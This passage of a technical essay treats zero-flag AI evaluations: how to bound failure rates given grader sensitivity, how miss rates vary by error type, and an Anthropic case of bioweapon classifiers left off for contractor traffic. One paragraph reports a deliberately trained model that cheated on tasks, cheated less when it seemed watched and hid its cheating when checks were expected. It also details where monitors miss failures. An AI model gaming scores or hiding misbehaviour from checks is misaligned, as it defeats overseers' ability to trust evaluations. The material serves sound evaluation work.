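Averaging is also useful for making decisions. Suppose the system will produce 100,000 outputs, each failure costs $100, and a $10,000 human review of every output would prevent all failures. With uniform priors and the full posterior, the evaluator expects 44 failures, which would cost $4,400, so the review is too expensive. Using the two-part bound as the estimate would put the cost of failures at $21,800 and make the review look worthwhile.

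Expected loss can also be bounded using a set of priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a method by Giacomini and Kitagawa that puts a prior only on what the data can reveal and allows every distribution for the rest. For a grader with no false flags, the method puts a prior on the detected rate q and allows any distribution for sensitivity s within its range. With a uniform prior on q, the expected detected rate is 0.033%. If sensitivity could be anything from 50% to 100%, the highest expected failure rate is twice that, or about 67 failures and $6,700, so the review is still too expensive. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* recommends rules of this kind, which choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The same set of priors gives an upper credible bound of 0.20%, which matches the range bound from the confidence approach.

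The main argument against averaging is that the bound may depend on a prior that nobody can check. Researchers can partly test the bound by calculating how often it would be wrong. Particle physicists have done this for similar averages, and *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation* found that the intervals covered the true value somewhat more often than necessary. *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* cautions that such findings apply to a flat prior, and that researchers have to repeat the check for each problem and each prior.

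The averaged bound in the running example passes this check for reasonable graders. With 3,000 outputs, 20 known failures and a uniform prior on s, it is too low in at most 4.3% of studies if the true sensitivity is 50% or more. It fails the check for a grader with zero sensitivity, which would miss all 20 known failures. The averaged bound would then be 13%, which would be too low in every study if the system's true failure rate were 20%. The two-part method gives no bound when the grader misses all 20 known failures.

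Balch and Martin (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, raise a more general objection. When analysts calculate the probability that two objects in orbit will collide, poorer tracking data can lower the answer even though the satellites are no safer, because the uncertainty spreads the probability over more positions in which they miss each other. Averaging over a grader's sensitivity does not have this particular defect, because spreading the distribution for s around the same mean can only raise the bound. Balch and Martin also prove that any method whose conclusions are probabilities will often assign a high probability to some false statement, and the blind grader is an example.

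### Arguments about worst-case bounds

The two-part bound uses no prior and has its stated coverage whatever the true sensitivity. *Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008) describes a lively debate over whether coverage must hold for every value of the unknown quantity or only on average over those values.

For AI graders, the choice of method depends partly on who relies on the bound. A company that uses one grader for all its tests has one sensitivity, and good graders elsewhere don't compensate for a poor one. If its grader's true sensitivity is 60% and the company reports a bound of 0.132%, a system with a failure rate just above that will get zero flags 9% of the time. For this company, coverage at every sensitivity is worth accepting a higher bound. Averaging over sensitivities better fits a regulator who reads reports from many companies with different graders, provided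 the prior matches the graders in use.

Critics reply that worst-case bounds can be too wide to act on. With 3,000 unflagged outputs, the averaged bound already meets a target of 0.15%, but the two-part bound would need about 4,370. Collecting the extra 1,370 or so is a small burden for most automated tests but a serious one when each trial is a mile on a public road or a week of work by an AI agent.

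Describing a prior coarsely can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands an assessor needs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many demands a program must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. A uniform prior on the failure rate requires 4,602 demands. If the assessor instead keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, and uses the worst prior that matches them, the requirement rises to 46,861. They prove that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the intervals become finer.

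Worst-case reasoning can also make poor use of related evidence. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough to support the claim about human-level safety. The assessor is 80% sure that a new version is no worse. Supporting the same claim about the new version requires around 170 million more miles under worst-case reasoning. This is because the least favourable prior assigns the remaining 20% to the case where the old version is excellent and the new one is inadequate, and in that case the old record is not useful evidence about the new version. Zhao and colleagues defend the result on the grounds that the assessor has stated a weaker belief about the new version than about the old one.

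The last objection is that choosing a range also takes judgement. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their method still needs an expert's beliefs, and that these can strongly influence the result. The choice of e in the formula for a partly known distribution is also a judgement that can strongly affect the bound. With s_L at 56.3%, raising e from 2.5% to 4.5% increases the bound from 0.217% to 0.311%. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such small probabilities. A worst-case bound requires fewer assumptions than a full prior, but each one can affect the result more.

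### Graders with much validation data and with none

How much the choice of method changes the bound depends on the validation set. The table uses 3,000 unflagged outputs throughout, and the averaged bounds use the cut posterior.

| Method | No validation | 16 of 20 caught | 800 of 1,000 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, uniform prior on s | 0.67% | 0.132% | 0.125% |
| Averaged, Jeffreys prior on s | 4.3% | 0.130% | 0.125% |
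| Range, s_L = 50% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Two-part, equal split | None | 0.218% | 0.159% |
| Two-part, 4.9% for q and 0.1% for s | None | 0.231% | 0.132% |

With 1,000 known failures, the prior no longer makes a visible difference, and the two-part bound with the uneven split is within 6% of the averaged bound. The two-part bound also holds at every sensitivity, so there is little reason to report another bound. The range bound is now needlessly high, because the validation data support an s_L much higher than 50%.

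Without validation, the averaged bound and the expected loss depend mostly on the prior. The two-part method correctly gives no bound, because an untested grader might catch nothing. The range method gives the lowest figure in the column, 0.20%, only because the evaluator has assumed that the grader catches at least half of this system's failures, which validation would otherwise have to establish. That figure is useful only to readers who already accept this assumption.

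## What evidence supports a minimum sensitivity for an AI grader

A claim that a grader catches at least half of a system's failures needs evidence about that system's failures. A catch rate measured on a validation set applies to the system only if the system's failures are a similar mix of types, because AI graders can catch some types much more often than others.

### Average sensitivity and the mix of failures

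Uneven sensitivity does not by itself break the formula for the bound. Suppose the system's failures fall into several types. Write w₁, w₂, … for the share of failures that belong to each type, and s₁, s₂, … for the grader's sensitivity to each. With no false flags, the grader flags an output with probability

q = p × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the average sensitivity over the failures the system produces. If the outputs are independent, the probability of zero flags is still (1 − q)^n, so this average replaces s. If two types of failure are equally common, a grader that catches every failure of one type and none of the other is as likely to flag nothing as a grader that catches each failure half the time.

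The error arises because the grader's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of failure types. In the running example, suppose 16 of the 20 known failures cited papers that don't exist, and the grader caught them all. The other four cited real papers that don't support the claim, and the grader missed them all. If these rates are exact, sensitivity is 80% only for a system whose failures have the same four-to-one mix. If half of a system's failures cite real papers that don't support the claim, sensitivity is 50% and the bound after 3,000 unflagged outputs is 0.20%. If nine in ten do, sensitivity is 10% and the bound is 1.0%. If all of them do, sensitivity is zero and there is no bound.

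Ordinary development can shift the mix of failures in this direction. Suppose an earlier version invented papers in 0.8% of its outputs and misused real ones in 0.2%, and the developer then used the grader's flags to remove 95% of the inventions. The new version fails in 0.24% of outputs, but the grader catches only a sixth of those failures. There is a 30% chance that the grader flags nothing in 3,000 outputs. If that happens, an evaluator who still assumes 80% sensitivity reports an upper bound of 0.125%, about half the true rate.

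An evaluator who knows the mix of failure types can weight the grader's sensitivity to each type by how common that type is. The evaluator can't estimate the mix from a test with no flags, because there are no identified failures to sort into types. If the mix is unknown, the defensible minimum is the lowest of the lower limits on sensitivity for the separate types, since the system's failures might all be of the type the grader detects least often.

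The evaluator can use the exact 97.5% limit from the two-part method for each type without correcting for the number of types. The lowest limit can exceed the grader's sensitivity to its worst type only if the limit for that type is too high, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. A weighted average of the limits needs a correction because it relies on all of them at once.

Dividing the validation set by failure type raises the bound, however. If the grader catches 20 of 20 known failures, the two-part bound is 0.148%. If the same 20 cover four types with five cases each, the lower limit on sensitivity for each type is 47.8% and the bound is 0.257%. To support a minimum sensitivity of 50% for one type, the grader has to catch six out of six known failures, or eight out of nine. A minimum of 80% takes 17 out of 17, or 25 out of 26. These results don't apply to failure types missing from the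 validation set.

### Miss rates by type of failure

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured sensitivity to each type of error on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. A program then plants a single error in a correct run and replays the edited actions, so the evaluator knows which runs are faulty. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 50 runs for each of six error types.

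The table covers three of the graders. One is a rule checker that applies eight fixed rules to each run. The other two use the same 14-billion-parameter language model, but one reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other reads every step and is instructed to check each one. The last column gives the two-part bound, with an equal split, that the step-by-step grader would support after 3,000 unflagged outputs if all of a system's failures were of that type.

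| Planted error | Rule checker | Reply-only grader | Step-by-step grader | Bound for the step-by-step grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the order again instead of the refund policy | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.132% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 50 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.132% |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.132% |
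| Refunded the wrong amount | 50 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.132% |
| Stopped before finishing | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 0.142% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 1.43% |
| None (correct runs flagged) | 0 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 | |

The step-by-step grader caught 257 of the 300 errors. Pooling all 300 gives a lower limit of about 81% on the grader's sensitivity and an upper bound of about 0.15% on the true failure rate. For a system whose mix of failures is unknown, the relevant lower limit is the 8.6% for invented promises, which makes the upper bound more than nine times as high.

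Even 8.6% may be too high a minimum. The program drew its invented promises from four fixed sentences. The grader caught the one about an apology voucher 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 faults. For those three, the lower limit on sensitivity is 0.06%, which is too low to bound the true failure rate below 100%. Mohammadi noticed the split only afterwards, and any grader will have some type of fault it never catches if the faults are divided finely enough. A reasonable rule is to separate a type if the system's failures could plausibly all belong to it. Courier promises would qualify if a support agent made them habitually.

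The rule checker gives no bound for a system that fetches the wrong record, because none of its rules requires the agent to read the refund policy. Its results are compatible with a sensitivity of up to 7% for this error, but even 7% would give a bound of 1.4%. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires every step of the procedure in the correct order, and it caught all 50 of the scripted agent's cases without flagging a correct run. The rule fit a real AI agent less well. It flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original checker had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated a request more than once or without checking eligibility.

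### When a catch is not a detection

The reply-only grader flagged 17 of the 50 runs that fetched the wrong record, but this 34% is only the rate at which it flags such requests, whether or not the run is faulty. The error doesn't change the reply, so the grader read the same text as it did for the correct version of the run. For the four errors that leave the reply unchanged, it gave the same verdict on all 151 pairs in which it graded both versions. Treating the 34% as a sensitivity, with an interval from 22% to 48%, would wrongly give a two-part bound of about 0.6%.

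Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct versions flagged. For the reply-only grader, this is zero on all four of those errors. The comparison is necessary because a grader can catch most errors by flagging nearly everything. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the errors and all 100 correct runs.

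A grader that flags a third of correct runs would almost never return zero flags in 3,000 ordinary requests, but it could on a narrower set. All 33 of its false alarms came from three kinds of request, and it flagged none of the 50 correct runs from the other three. A test of only those other three kinds would probably produce no flags even if the agent fetched the wrong record every time, and a bound calculated from the 34% would be badly wrong.

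If people review every flag and can see the steps, the 17 catches count, because the reviewers would find the error. The grader is then in effect choosing about 1,000 of the 3,000 runs by chance for people to read. Reading 1,000 runs at random would give nearly the same bound, about 0.3%, and would not leave out whole kinds of request.

### Changes that lower a grader's sensitivity

A grader's sensitivity is specific to its combination of model, instructions and software. Mohammadi gave the 14-billion-parameter model every step of each run but asked it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. The model caught 6 of the 50 wrong-record errors, compared with all 50 when it was told to check each step. With the lower sensitivity, the two-part bound for that error would rise from 0.132% to 2.7%.

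The software that runs the model also affected the graders' verdicts. With the same model, instructions and runs, but a newer version of that software, the reply-only grader's flag rates on the four errors that don't change the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The step-by-step grader changed its verdict on only 8 of 400 runs, all with errors that do change the reply.

A grader validated on one system's outputs may also be less sensitive on another's because the outputs differ in ways unrelated to the failure, such as style. *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 study of graders for harmful text, found that output style alone could change a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If the sensitivity of the running example's grader fell by that much, from 80% to 56%, the known-sensitivity bound would rise from 0.125% to 0.178%.

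Asking the same grader several times has limited benefit. Mohammadi applied the step-by-step grader three times to each run and took a majority vote, which caught 8 of the 50 invented promises, one fewer than a single reading. In 32 of the 42 misses, none of the three readings flagged the run. Counting a run as flagged if any reading flagged it would have caught 18 of the 50, but would also have flagged 2% of correct runs, or about 60 in a test of 3,000.

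Automated filters applied after the grader can discard real failures, just as human reviewers can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of how the company's staff use its models. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a second stage of this monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. A second stage that discards half of the failures the grader caught doubles the bound. thezvi adds that the loss would be more worrying if it followed a pattern, because some types of failure might then never pass the second stage.

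### Where known failures come from

Planting errors is the easiest way to collect many known failures. The evaluator knows the right label for each one, can make as many of each type as needed, and can compare every faulty output with its correct version. But planted errors cover only the types that somebody thought of, and they may be easier to spot than real ones. In 75 of Mohammadi's planted cases, the agent refunded too much but its reply still gave the authorised amount, so a grader that read the steps could also notice the mismatch. When a real model ran the support desk, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had refunded, so there was no such mismatch to notice.

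Mohammadi also tested the step-by-step grader on that real agent's failures. The rule checker and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs out of 60, all of which had stopped too early. The grader caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The lower limit on sensitivity is 75.7% from the planted cases and 19.2% from the real ones, which give upper bounds on the true failure rate of 0.162% and 0.64%. In all seven runs the grader missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that read like a resolution, which the planting program never produced.

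There are only thirteen cases, and they are not independent, because ten of them came from requests about orders that had already been refunded. The same model also ran the agent and graded it. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust a minimum sensitivity based only on planted errors.

Historical failures come from earlier versions of the system, user complaints or people reading its outputs. They are real, but which types they include depends on how they were found. If the grader found them, it will appear to catch nearly all of them. Complaints leave out failures that users don't notice. Mohammadi's 13 real failures were all early stops, partly because the rule checker can't detect a wrong record or an invented promise. The agent may have made those errors too. Developers also tend to fix the failures they know about, so the old mix of failures is a poor guide to the new version.

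A third source is a model that its developer has deliberately made faulty, which can supply many examples of a failure that normal systems rarely produce. In one experiment that thezvi describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, and the model often cheated on its tasks. It cheated significantly less when the task appeared to be a test for cheating, and it often tried to hide the cheating if it knew somebody would check. With no score or grader, it behaved much like a normal model. A grader's sensitivity to this model's failures therefore depends on the setting in which the evaluator collects them. Even high sensitivity to them doesn't show that the grader would catch similar failures that arose without deliberate training.

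When the sources disagree, the evaluator should use the lowest limit unless there is reason to think the corresponding failures can't occur in the system under test. In Mohammadi's case, invented promises set the minimum at 8.6%. Without them, the real early stops would set it at 19.2%.

### A scan of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's risk report also contains a large test that confirmed no failures. The company runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting for internal use switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). No flags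 were recorded in those eleven months, and none would have been recorded however many contractors had sought help building a weapon.

Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors had typed. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though they judged a handful of conversations potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

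If failure means clear misuse, the confirmed count is zero. Contractors are a better unit than exchanges, since a person who wanted to build a weapon would probably have asked more than once. Sensitivity is then the probability that the scan and the review together would have exposed such a person. Dividing three by 133 million exchanges would give an extremely low rate, about one in 36 million at 80% sensitivity, but exchanges by the same person are not independent, and the scan counted transcripts rather than exchanges. The middle column treats the 50,000 contractors as independent draws and applies to future contractors hired in the same way. The last column uses the batch formula for a log the grader has read in full.

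| Sensitivity of scan and review together | Upper bound on the share of contractors | Most cases the logs could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 in 13,400 | 1 |
| 50% | About 1 in 8,300 | 4 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,700 | 28 |
| 1% | About 1 in 170 | 298 |

The Next Web doesn't give the scanner's sensitivity, so we can't tell from its account which row applies. The 1,135 flags on Anthropic's own teams and red-teamers at least show that the scanner was working on this traffic. Somebody could also have estimated its sensitivity by counting how many red-teaming conversations contained harmful requests and how many of those it flagged.

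The sensitivity may have been lower for some types of misuse because the scan read only the contractors' side of each conversation. If a request looked innocent and only the answer was dangerous, the scanner, like Mohammadi's reply-only grader, never received the evidence.

The other reason is how the red-teaming transcripts were handled. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted one of its vendors could probably have hired a threat actor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would have been among the 378 transcripts. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from these, each had about an 8% chance of being read. Even if the scan and the readers were perfect, finding all 30 harmless would not rule out, at 95% confidence, up to 34 harmful transcripts among the 378.

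Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This judgement about how much help a short conversation can give may well be right, but the grader's zero flags add little support for it without a figure for sensitivity. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind, which it has not yet found, are now more likely.

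Regular checks with known failures would have exposed the original fault much sooner. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the case, recommends sending known violations through a filter at intervals to confirm that it still responds. It treats a single missed violation as a sign that the whole filter has failed, which is too strict for a grader with 80% sensitivity. An evaluator can instead mix the 20 known failures into the 3,000 outputs and grade everything together. If the grader flags about 16 of the 20 and none of the 3,000 outputs, a software fault during the test can't explain the clean result.

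### What a zero-flag report should state

Readers can check a bound, or replace its assumptions with their own, if the report gives the following information:

- The number of outputs, how the evaluator sampled them, what counts as one output, and how many independent prompts or people they came from.
- The definition of a failure, including how the evaluator treated borderline cases.
- The grader's model, version, instructions and software, and which parts of each output it received.
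- The number of raw flags, how many of them people read, and how many they dismissed.
- The number of known failures of each type and how many the grader caught, with their source and the people or method that confirmed them.
- The number of flags on sound outputs, preferably on correct versions of the same cases.
- Whether the known failures went through the same filters and reviewers as the test outputs, and whether this happened during the test or separately.
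- The minimum sensitivity, the reasons for it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the result.
- The bound itself, with the method, the confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and whether it applies to future outputs or to the batch.
- The same bound at lower sensitivities, such as 50%, 20% and 10%.
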